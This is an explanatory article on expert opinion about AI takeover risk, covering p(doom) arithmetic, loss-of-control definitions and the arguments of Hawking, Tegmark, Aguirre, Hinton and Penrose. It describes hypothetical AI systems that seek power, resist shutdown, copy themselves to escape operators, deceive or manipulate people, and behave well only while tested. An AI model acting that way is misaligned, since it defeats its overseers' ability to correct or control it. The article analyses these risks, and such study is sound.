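# Expert opinion on the risk of AI takeover: what physicists, military analysts and futurists have said, and how far to trust it

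## What is an expert being asked when asked about AI takeover?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would hold decisive power over the world, and people could not take it back. Novelists and film-makers have used the idea for generations, and scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether it could really happen. Physicists, military analysts and futurists have also taken public positions on it, and their views differ widely. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) list expert estimates of the chance of disaster that range from 0% to almost 100%.

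Some of that gap is real disagreement about what machines will be able to do and how people will respond, but much of it arises because experts interpret the question differently. One expert may be thinking of everyone dying by 2035 and another of humans gradually losing control by 2100, and a newspaper can report both answers as "the risk from AI".

### Takeover, extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

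Extinction means the death of every human being, so a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors does not count. Disempowerment means that humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Loss of control can be a much smaller event, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

An AI takeover need not kill anyone. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person or institution rules the world. On Growiec and Prettner's list of outcomes, the best is a takeover by a system that shares human goals and can correct its own mistakes. Extinction could also happen without a takeover, if a small group of people used an obedient AI system to design a pathogen. And an AI agent that gets out of a company's test environment and runs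 for a week on rented servers has escaped its operators without coming close to ruling the world.

A takeover also doesn't require a revolt. Growiec and Prettner expect firms to hand decisions to machines to save money, and their competitors to follow to avoid going out of business. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research for policymakers, calls this "passive" loss of control and distinguishes it from the "active" kind, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it.

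Official definitions of loss of control differ. A safety-engineering paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that resisted shutdown for one afternoon might meet the first definition but would not meet the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) stays close to the second definition but includes cases where people release a system on purpose. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. So an expert who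 calls loss of control likely may mean a brief incident at one company or the end of human rule.

### The four-step argument

The case for expecting a takeover has many versions, most of which come down to this:

1. Machines surpass people at the kinds of work that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
2. Some of those machines pursue aims that nobody intended.
3. They gain the means to act on those aims on a large scale.
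4. People fail to stop them.

Every later disagreement about takeover is about one of these steps. For example, someone who thinks human-level machines are centuries away doubts the first step, and an officer who believes no general would connect an unreliable program to a weapon doubts the third.

The second step is the one with small, plain examples, although it sounds the most like fiction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in place. Researchers call such a system "misaligned". This one is harmless. The worry about stronger systems rests on a further thesis, instrumental convergence. According to this thesis, systems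 with very different goals, and no hatred of humans, would all tend to seek survival, resources and power, because these help with almost any goal.

The third step is separate because a system that seeks power may not be able to get it. Carlsmith lists the routes open to such a system (hacking, money, extra computing hardware, paid or deceived human helpers, automated factories) and notes that each has limits. Science needs laboratories and physical experiments, for instance, and large installations are hard to hide. He also warns against assuming that a system that is better than humans can do anything. Its chances of gaining power also depend heavily on where people deploy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can access, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example,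 has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

At Carlsmith's fourth step, what he calls "correction" has to fail. A laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can switch it off, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world is much harder to stop. He expects early failures in weak systems to serve as warnings, and he cites precedents both for heeding warnings and for failing to act on them adequately. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, whereas the climate is still warming even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

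Carlsmith uses six premises, while the list above has four. His last is that permanent disempowerment would be an "existential catastrophe", meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his premises more plainly and also separates losing power from suffering a catastrophe. None of the six premises requires that anybody die, so it is a mistake to quote Carlsmith's total as a probability of extinction.

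### Putting numbers on the steps

People who discuss these questions often give their p(doom), an informal term for their probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. They often do not say which disaster they mean or what period the estimate covers.

As an invented example of where such a figure might come from, suppose someone thinks the first step is very likely (80%), the second more likely than not (60%), the third a coin toss (50%) and the fourth somewhat unlikely (40%). The total is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.096, or about one in ten, even though only the last step is below even odds. With 90% at every step the total is 66%, and with 30% it is under 1%. Two people's totals can therefore differ by a factor of about eighty without either person being certain about any step.

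Multiplying the figures is only correct if each is a conditional probability, the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. The 40% above has to mean "40%, given that powerful machines exist, have unintended aims and have gained the means to act". People find these probabilities hard to estimate because the steps probably share causes. Setting the first step aside, suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out very hard to control or easy to control. Each of the other three steps has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and a careless forecaster multiplies three 0.5s together and reports 12.5%. The right answer is about 36%, because once the second step has happened, AI is probably hard to control. The chance of the third step should therefore rise to 82%, and if that happens too, the chance of the fourth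 should rise to 89%.

Dependence between the steps can also make a later step less likely. If machines with unintended aims cause visible damage early on, governments and companies may become alarmed, which would make the fourth step less likely than it first looked.

Carlsmith estimated the risk up to 2070 by assigning probabilities to six premises. He gave 65% to powerful planning systems becoming feasible, 80% to strong incentives to build them, 40% to safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones, 65% to some of these causing more than a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, 40% to that growing into the disempowerment of humanity, and 95% to this being a catastrophe. The product is about 5%. The same beliefs could also be reported as about 8%, assuming only that such systems become feasible, or as 38%, assuming that the first four premises have all come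 true, including the trillion-dollar damage.

He did not put much weight on the result. He warned that people fail to imagine the earlier premises as true when judging later ones, that adding premises tends to lower the total, and that the total is a lower bound because it excludes disasters outside his six premises. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%. Because the range is so wide, the argument is more useful for finding where people disagree than for estimating the risk.

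People can also reach similar totals for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner use a different set of branches: whether AI able to outdo people at all economic work arrives, whether it takes over, whether its goals are misaligned, and, if they are not, whether it later goes wrong and cannot correct itself. If all four are given 50%, the chance of doom is about 19%. If arrival is certain, takeover and misalignment are each 30%, and later failure is 50%, it is about 20%. The first set of values is close to having no opinion, while the second describes someone who is sure the technology is coming and fairly confident that people will stay in charge. Growiec and Prettner match sets like these to the public totals of well-known people, but they chose the step values themselves as illustrations, and to their knowledge nobody had yet asked experts for such values.

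Some people who take the risk seriously have criticized the use of p(doom). Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists some of the things it can refer to: death from AI within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person), or soon after superintelligence (a system far beyond the best humans at nearly all of them). Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, objects that a useful figure has to be conditional on what people do. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he proposes asking instead what minimum policy would prevent extinction. His objection seems right as far as it goes, because a forecast that assumes governments will act answers a different question from one that assumes they won't.

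### The same percentage over different periods

In late 2026, several well-known scientists put the risk of extinction at roughly 10% over ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, it would be about 1%. The chance of surviving one decade would be 90%, so the chance of surviving three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, which leaves a 27% risk over thirty years. By 2100, the risk would reach 54%.

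Suppose someone else says "10% by 2100". Spread evenly, that is about 1.4% for the coming decade, a seventh of the first person's estimate, though the two would look the same in a headline.

Assuming a constant yearly risk simplifies the calculation, but few people who give these figures have that assumption in mind. Someone who thinks the risk is concentrated in the years when the first very capable systems appear can consistently say 10% for the next decade and 12% for the century. Growiec and Prettner also allow for the opposite pattern, in which a takeover goes well at first and the risk builds up unnoticed for years afterwards. Readers can't convert an expert's ten-year figure into a hundred-year one without knowing which pattern the expert has in mind.

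### How expert opinion reaches the public

The least precise estimates are remarks made in interviews. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said on a podcast that there was "maybe" something like a 10–20% chance of AI takeover with many or most humans dead. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reported his words accurately, but its headline gave only the top of the range. Such a remark is good evidence that a well-informed person takes the danger seriously, but poor evidence of how large the danger is, because the quoted words don't specify a timeframe or any conditions.

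A signed letter shows that many people will put their names to one sentence. It gives no probabilities, and it cannot show what share of a profession agrees, because nobody counts those who read it and declined to sign.

Surveys put the same question to everyone, though they only capture the views of people who reply, and the question may bundle outcomes together, as the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers do with extinction and permanent disempowerment. Readers also need to know which average is being reported. If five experts answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, the sum divided by five, is about 23%, mostly because of the one expert who answered 90%. Both averages are valid, but the median describes the typical respondent, while the mean also reflects a minority's very high estimates.

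Forecasting panels recruit people with a measured record of accuracy, have participants debate and revise their forecasts, or both. This is an advantage on questions that resolve within a few years, but scoring doesn't work for extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite the forecasting website Metaculus, where the average forecast in March 2026 put human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that due to AI. They repeat a warning that such forecasts are probably too optimistic, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts survival loses no points if no one is left to score the forecast.

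In a scenario study, analysts try to work out how a machine could cause the disaster and what obstacles it would face. Such a study can show that a route is blocked or open, but it provides little evidence of how likely anyone is to take it. Failing to find a route also does not prove that none exists. Committee reports mostly describe the spread of opinion. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) records that some experts find loss of control implausible, some find it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because of its severity.

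A physicist here is someone who trained and did research in physics, even if they later left the field. A defence analyst studies war or security for a living, whether in the armed forces, in a ministry or at an institute such as RAND, an American research organisation that began as an air force project. A futurist is known mainly for long-range forecasts about technology and society, and needs no particular qualification. The groups overlap. Herman Kahn trained in physics, analysed nuclear war at RAND and then became a famous futurist. Max Tegmark became known for his work in cosmology before moving into AI research and co-founding the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton is harder to classify because he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, but has spent his career as a computer scientist.

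## Why have some physicists warned of a machine takeover?

The best-known warnings by physicists date from 2014, when Siri and a computer that won a television quiz still counted as landmarks of AI. That May, Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge theorist of black holes, wrote an article for The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two physicists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for his work on the strong nuclear force. The film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, and the four argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be humanity's worst mistake. The headline named only Hawking, and Time later quoted the article as his alone.

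They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They gave no probability or date for a disaster. They mostly complained that the risks were being neglected. If an alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, they wrote, people would do more than promise to leave the lights on, yet that was roughly how the world was preparing for AI. They named four non-profit institutes as exceptions, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. CSER's *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines* listed Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as advisers to the centre, so the article was partly an appeal for a small research field by some of its supporters.

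Hawking gave his most famous warning that December, when an interviewer asked about a new Intel system he was trying out to help him communicate. "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race," he said, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. He was talking about machines that match or surpass people, and he called the simpler AI of the day very useful. He argued that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution would hold humans back until machines "superseded" them. That word could mean that everyone dies or that people lose their dominant position.

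The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". But he said nobody could know whether a machine smarter than us would help, ignore or destroy us. His view was closer to Hawking's than it seemed, since Hawking had only said what AI "could" do.

The fear is older than the physicists' warnings. A reply to Hawking in The Conversation quoted the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who wrote in 1967 that the dangers were very serious even though very intelligent machines were nowhere in sight. He also expected the machines to arrive suddenly, with researchers going from no practical experience of serious machine intelligence to having very intelligent machines in perhaps a month. That prediction now looks wrong, because researchers have worked with increasingly capable systems for years.

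### The argument from physical possibility

What the physicists added was a reason to think that machines can surpass people at all. It takes up only a few lines of the 2014 article, and it runs like this:

1. A brain is an arrangement of particles, and thinking is a computation that those particles carry out.
2. No known law of physics makes this arrangement the best possible one for computing.
3. Machines that compute better than brains are therefore possible.
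4. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that surpassed people could design a better machine, which could design a better one again.

Someone who believes that thinking is more than computation can reject the first claim. But if thinking is computation, the second claim is hard to reject, because the human brain is unlikely to be the best thinking device that physics allows. Evolution produced a brain that runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through a birth canal, and sends signals along nerves at around 100 metres per second at best. Signals in a computer travel about a million times faster, and a data centre can be as large as its owners can afford.

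The third claim, that no law of physics forbids such a machine, is weak evidence that one will be built soon. No law of physics forbids a crewed voyage to another star either, but nobody concludes from this that one will leave in the next few decades. Physics can rule a machine out, but if physics permits it, when it gets built depends on engineering, money and luck. Of the four authors, only Russell worked in AI.

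The fourth claim depends on how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. Suppose each machine designs a successor that is 10% better. After fifty rounds, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as good as the first. But if each round brings only half the percentage gain of the previous one, progress levels off at about 21% above the starting point. The authors, citing the mathematician I. J. Good, said only that an explosive transition is "possible", and the argument supports no stronger claim.

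Together, the four claims establish only the first step of the case for a takeover, that machines can surpass people. A machine could outthink everyone alive and still do exactly what its owners intended. It could also have unintended aims but no way to act on them, or it could start to act and lose its power supply. The physicists needed other arguments for the remaining steps, and the ones they gave have little to do with physics.

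### From smarter machines to lost control

Tegmark's best-known argument about unintended aims is an analogy with ants. In an October 2015 interview, Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he described someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who finds an anthill in the area about to be flooded. This person doesn't hate ants, but has the power to decide and cares more about the project, so the ants drown. Tegmark wanted humans to avoid ending up in the ants' position.

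He also used the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Here the machine does exactly what its owner says, but the owner has asked for the wrong thing. This example is now less convincing than the one about the ants, because current language models are fairly good at guessing what a person means by a careless instruction. The ant example still holds because the builder of the dam understands what the ants need but does not care about it. Making machines better at understanding what people want does not guarantee that they will care about it.

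In their 2014 article, the four scientists imagined a machine gaining power by outsmarting financial markets, inventing faster than human researchers, manipulating leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand. In 2015 Tegmark told a version in which he owned the first superhuman AI. He said he could soon be the richest man in the world, with great power over humanity's future although nobody had voted for him. A person ends up in charge in that story, so it is not an AI takeover. But it shows that intelligence might be turned into power through ordinary routes such as trading, patents and persuasion, which an AI system with its own aims could also use.

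Hawking argued that people would fail to stop such a system because they evolve slowly. That is a poor reason, since bacteria evolve far faster than people do, and people have mostly held their own against them through medicine and sanitation rather than by evolving. A better version of his point is that medicine and sanitation came from human intelligence, and such a system would be more intelligent than people.

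Tegmark has put more weight on human behaviour. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. He thought governments would probably launch a mission to deflect a real asteroid, whereas people had met warnings about AI with denial, mockery and resignation. But the comparison assumes that superintelligence is coming, which sceptics doubt, whereas astronomers can measure an asteroid's path.

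His most recent estimate also depends on what people do. He told CBS News in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026) that, given a "completely unfettered race to build billions of superintelligent robots", the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%". This estimate is for loss of control, not extinction. The condition also accounts for much of the high figure. If billions of superintelligent robots exist, machines have already surpassed people and have bodies to act with, so only the machines' aims and the human response remain uncertain.

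Tegmark's estimate of the overall risk would also depend on how likely he thinks the race is. As an invented example, someone might put the chance of losing control at 60% after an unrestrained race and 10% if governments step in. If they gave even odds to governments stepping in, the overall risk would be 35%. In the same report Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called today's systems "nowhere near" the general capabilities of humans. She and Tegmark disagree about how close machines with those capabilities are, but she could accept his "way above 50%" and still think the race he describes is a long way off.

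### Aguirre's case against building superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist who helped found the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, has written the longest argument of this kind by a physicist. In *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), he argued that governments should prevent anyone from building superintelligence, at least until people know how to do it safely. On the essay's website, he describes the views as his own, though compatible with the institute's.

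Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that plays Go better than any person is intelligent but not general. A chatbot that waits for instructions is quite general but has little autonomy. Aguirre thinks the danger lies in systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three, because that combination makes people effective and would allow machines to replace them entirely.

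Next he argues that nobody could control such a system if it were strongly superhuman. Engineers train a neural network towards a goal without specifying how to reach it, and they cannot work out its methods from the billions of numbers inside it. He asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

The question alone doesn't settle the matter. A chess player cannot predict the moves of a strong chess program and will certainly lose to it, but the player can close the laptop at any time. Aguirre's argument also requires the system to have goals that conflict with being switched off and the means to prevent it. He claims both, since he expects superhuman AI to have "every incentive" to improve itself further. This is the instrumental convergence thesis again, so his argument depends on whether that thesis is true.

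The rest of Aguirre's case does not depend on AI disobeying people. Companies are racing for a share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and governments fear that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Each competitor expects AI to give it power. Aguirre thinks they are all mistaken, because people will hand over more work and decisions as the systems become faster and cheaper, until the systems hold the power instead of their nominal owners. He adds that even if every AI system did what its makers wanted, a major power might go to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage first.

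Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would track and cap the computing power used to train and run large AI systems. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, and the most dangerous systems would need safety guarantees before anyone built them. He considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Industry could keep building what he calls Tool AI, systems that are powerful but lack at least one of the three properties. However, designers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a cap that is safe today might let a dangerous system through in a few years.

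Aguirre also overstates how far experts agree. He writes that the vast majority of them no longer find it tenable that smarter-than-human AGI is decades away. A year and a half later, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills.

### Geoffrey Hinton's 10%

Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize is in physics, but he won it for his work on machine learning, as NDTV Profit noted in *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Listing him among both the worried physicists and the worried AI researchers would count his opinion twice.

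Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. When the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton about this estimate on 9 September 2026, he said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that 1% would be "very foolish", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He added that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate. He had earlier called such numbers "a wild guess" and a "gut feeling" on CNN, as International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

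These statements are hard to reconcile. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how Hinton can rule out 1%. He could reply that giving a low number implies more knowledge than anyone has, but someone who thinks 10% is too high could say the same about 10%.

His earlier figures are the same but refer to different outcomes. In December 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance of human extinction within thirty years, in an interview covered by The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. The following April he told CBS there was a 10–20% chance of AI eventually taking control from humans, as TechSpot reported. A takeover could leave people alive, so the second figure should be higher than the first unless he thinks a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

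In an October 2026 interview with the Guardian, Hinton returned to an estimate of 10–20% for extinction, now over the next few decades. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, dates his first estimate, about 10%, to 2023. The percentage has changed little in three years, but he now expects the danger much sooner. According to a report of the September broadcast, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), he said that he once expected it in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps ten or less.

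Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had complained in September that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. According to DoNews, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might happen. He said people would refuse to get into a car with a 10% chance of overturning. This seems the right way to read him, though it means accepting most of Huang's criticism of the number. The exact number also matters less on this reading, since few people would get into the car at 1% either.

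The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) transcribes an exchange in which Derbyshire asked Hinton how AI could kill everyone. He first said that it was not worth speculating, because something much smarter than us would have so many ways to do it. When she pressed him for an example, he mentioned chaos caused just by talking to people, biological and computer viruses, and devastating cyberattacks. These could do enormous harm, but he did not explain how any of them would kill everyone.

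He has said more about manipulation. He told *60 Minutes* in 2023 that an AI system would be very good at convincing people because it would have learned from every novel ever written and all the books by Machiavelli. Fortune (2024) cited this alongside his fear that AI systems will write code to change how they learn.

Hinton expects any superintelligence to develop a strong desire to survive and gain more power. As a remedy, he suggests giving it something like a maternal instinct. According to Fortune (2025), he said that a baby controlling its mother was the only example he could cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Mothers developed this instinct through a long evolutionary history, but nobody knows how to train an equivalent into a machine and check that it has worked.

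In the same week as Hinton's comments, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But Christiano, Hubinger and Coxon all come from AI research, so the warnings of September 2026 are weak evidence of what physicists think.

### What the open letters asked for

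Physicists have probably had more influence as organisers than as forecasters. Tegmark and Aguirre founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and others, and the institute has asked for more in each successive open letter. The January 2015 letter called for research to make AI systems reliable and beneficial, so that they do what people want. Hawking, Russell and Elon Musk signed it, as did many AI researchers, who had little reason to refuse because it did not call for a halt to AI development.

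The letter of March 2023 asked all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. Musk signed again, as did Tegmark, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world.

Two months later a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also mentions physicists, though most of the famous names are computer scientists and executives. No leaders from Meta had signed. The centre confirmed each signature by email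 or in person.

The statement was short because people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, according to its preamble, which DW quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* reports that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that brevity would unite experts who might disagree on specifics.

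That makes signatures easy to collect but hard to interpret. The signers could include someone who puts the risk at 0.5%, someone who puts it at 50%, and a biologist who worries only about terrorists using obedient machines to design a virus. A signature shows that the signer considers the risk serious enough to say so in public, which was newsworthy in 2023.

Critics questioned the motives behind the warning. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it. This may explain why some executives signed, but not why Hinton did, since he had left Google that year, or why professors with nothing to sell did. Nature objected instead, in an editorial, that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race for AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate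 the debate, which could be true even if the warning is correct.

The institute's statement of October 2025 went furthest. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. CBS News names Hinton among the signatories. Signatories from outside science included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Unlike the 2023 sentence, this statement commits its signatories to a policy. But someone could support the ban because they fear losing jobs to machines or a few companies becoming too powerful, while considering a takeover unlikely.

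### The Compton constant

None of these letters contains a probability, and the physicists' own numbers are guesses. Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate the probability that a superintelligent system escapes human control. He calls it the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a physicist who accepted the first atomic test in 1945 after a calculation indicated that it was very unlikely to set fire to the atmosphere.

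Tegmark and three of his students introduce the term in the conclusion of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025). They note that experts disagree on its value, with estimates ranging from negligible to so high that losing control would be the normal outcome. They put Hinton at the high end, which is hard to reconcile with his estimate of 10–20% unless they mean the risk once superintelligence exists. They hope that more realistic tests, in which weaker AI systems try to supervise stronger ones, will eventually produce a better estimate.

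They also show why a fairly small probability could matter. Suppose people keep switching on new superintelligent systems, each with the same chance *p* of escaping for good. The chance that people are still in control after *n* systems is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one new system a year, that chance falls to one half after about six and a half years if *p* is 10%, and after 69 years if *p* is 1%. With four a year, the 10% case reaches one half in about twenty months. For a 99% chance of staying in control through a hundred systems, *p* would have to be about one in 10,000. The frequency therefore matters as well as the risk each time, and the authors point out that policy might reduce the frequency.

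The formula treats every occasion as independent, with the same odds. In practice, engineers might learn from each system that stayed under control, or each new system might be harder to control than the last. So the supposed constant would vary with the system, its safeguards and its owner.

In May 2025 Tegmark said that companies had to calculate the chance of losing control, and that it was not enough to say they felt good about it, according to News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian report, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. PC Gamer reported that he had calculated a 90% likelihood that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity. This figure is not directly comparable with the "way above 50%" he gave CBS News in 2026, because the two estimates assume different conditions and concern different outcomes.

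Even the historical figure behind the name is uncertain. Engels and colleagues put Compton's limit at 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal, while the Guardian report gives slightly less than one in three million, from a 1959 interview. The figures differ by a factor of about ninety. But Compton's colleagues could at least use nuclear physics to calculate the risk, and the atmosphere could not change its behavior when tested. No comparable theory exists for a superintelligent machine, which might behave well only while being tested. For now, the companies' figures would mostly reflect their own assumptions. That may be enough for Tegmark, who wants several companies to agree on a method and so create political pressure for safety rules.

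## Why do other physicists doubt it?

Roger Penrose won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for his work on black holes, the subject that made Hawking famous. But he rejects the idea that thinking is a computation, which Hawking, Tegmark and their co-authors relied on. If Penrose is right, the first step of the argument that AI could take over fails, at least for today's computers. He told Times Higher Education that he doubted computers would take over the world because the idea was "unreal", not because he didn't want it to happen.

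### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

*Roger Penrose on “The Emperor's New Mind”* summarises the 1989 book in which he made his case. It relies on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that everything mathematicians can prove follows from some fixed set of rules, F, that a computer could apply.
2. If F includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel's method produces a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
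3. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then F cannot prove G. So G is true.
4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. The mathematician has now established something that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first line. The same happens with any other set of rules.

Adding G to the rules doesn't help, because the enlarged set has a new unprovable statement. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding is not rule-following. According to *Roger Penrose AI skepticism* (2021), a blog post about his views, not even a quantum computer would have this understanding. But Penrose (2019), in *AI, consciousness, computation and physical law*, maintained that consciousness results from physical processes, and he has said that a device that exploited the right physics could be genuinely intelligent, though his argument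 rules out a digital computer.

The weak point is the fourth line. The mathematician can see only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and a computer applying F can normally prove that too. To drop the "if", someone has to know that F is consistent. In *The Gödelian Mind*, eigenron explains that nobody can confirm a system's reliability using only the logic inside it. People can judge a simple system from outside it, but here F stands for all human mathematical reasoning. Nobody has written those rules down, and mathematicians have been wrong about much smaller systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege to point out a contradiction in the logic on which Frege had spent years trying to build arithmetic.

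Gödel's limit only covers consistent systems, so a mathematician might be a computer that makes mistakes. The logician Wesley Wrigley also argues, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, that the theorems do not rule out a computer that implements the mind. Nautilus' *Roger Penrose on why consciousness does not compute* sums up the usual view of Penrose's theory of consciousness, which is that he is brilliant but the theory is almost certainly wrong.

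Even if Penrose were right that computers understand nothing, they could still be dangerous, because the case for takeover risk depends on what machines can do. He uses examples from chess to argue that computers lack understanding, yet chess programs beat every human player. A system could also break into a bank or plan a military campaign without recognising the truth of G.

### How far away are the machines?

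The theoretical physicist Lawrence Krauss sees no barrier in principle to a self-aware machine, but has argued that one is a long way off. In *What, Me Worry?* (2015), he estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity uses. He put the brain's consumption at 10 watts. Closing that trillionfold gap would take about 40 doublings in efficiency, which at three years per doubling is 120 years, or until about 2135.

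Krauss's arithmetic is correct, but it gives the date when a computer would be as efficient as a brain, and a dangerous machine could use far more electricity than a brain does. On his figures, 13 doublings of efficiency would cut the requirement to about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, by around 2054. He was also estimating the needs of a machine with all the capacity of a mind, and a system might gain control with much less capacity.

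In the World Economic Forum's *Physicist Michio Kaku has some powerful predictions for the future* (2018), the physicist and futurist Michio Kaku also said that robots might become dangerous near the end of the century. He expected them to become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. Until late in the century, the only machines he worried about were automatic killing machines. In August 2023 he told CNN that chatbots were "glorified tape recorders", which splice together snippets of human writing from the web and cannot tell true from false.

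AI progress has not followed Kaku's ladder of animals. By autumn 2026 AI systems were producing research mathematics, which is hard to place on a scale from mouse to monkey. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it released hundreds more mathematical manuscripts. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), himself a doubter, accepts that many of the claimed results are correct.

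The Navier–Stokes result is still disputed. OpenAI's construction adds a specially designed outside force to the fluid, which the prize rules allow. Three mathematicians cited by Klainerman found discrepancies between the announced argument and the version a proof-checking program verified, so that verification does not settle whether the announced argument is correct. The October release also contained claims related to three other prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians cannot check papers as fast as AI can generate them.

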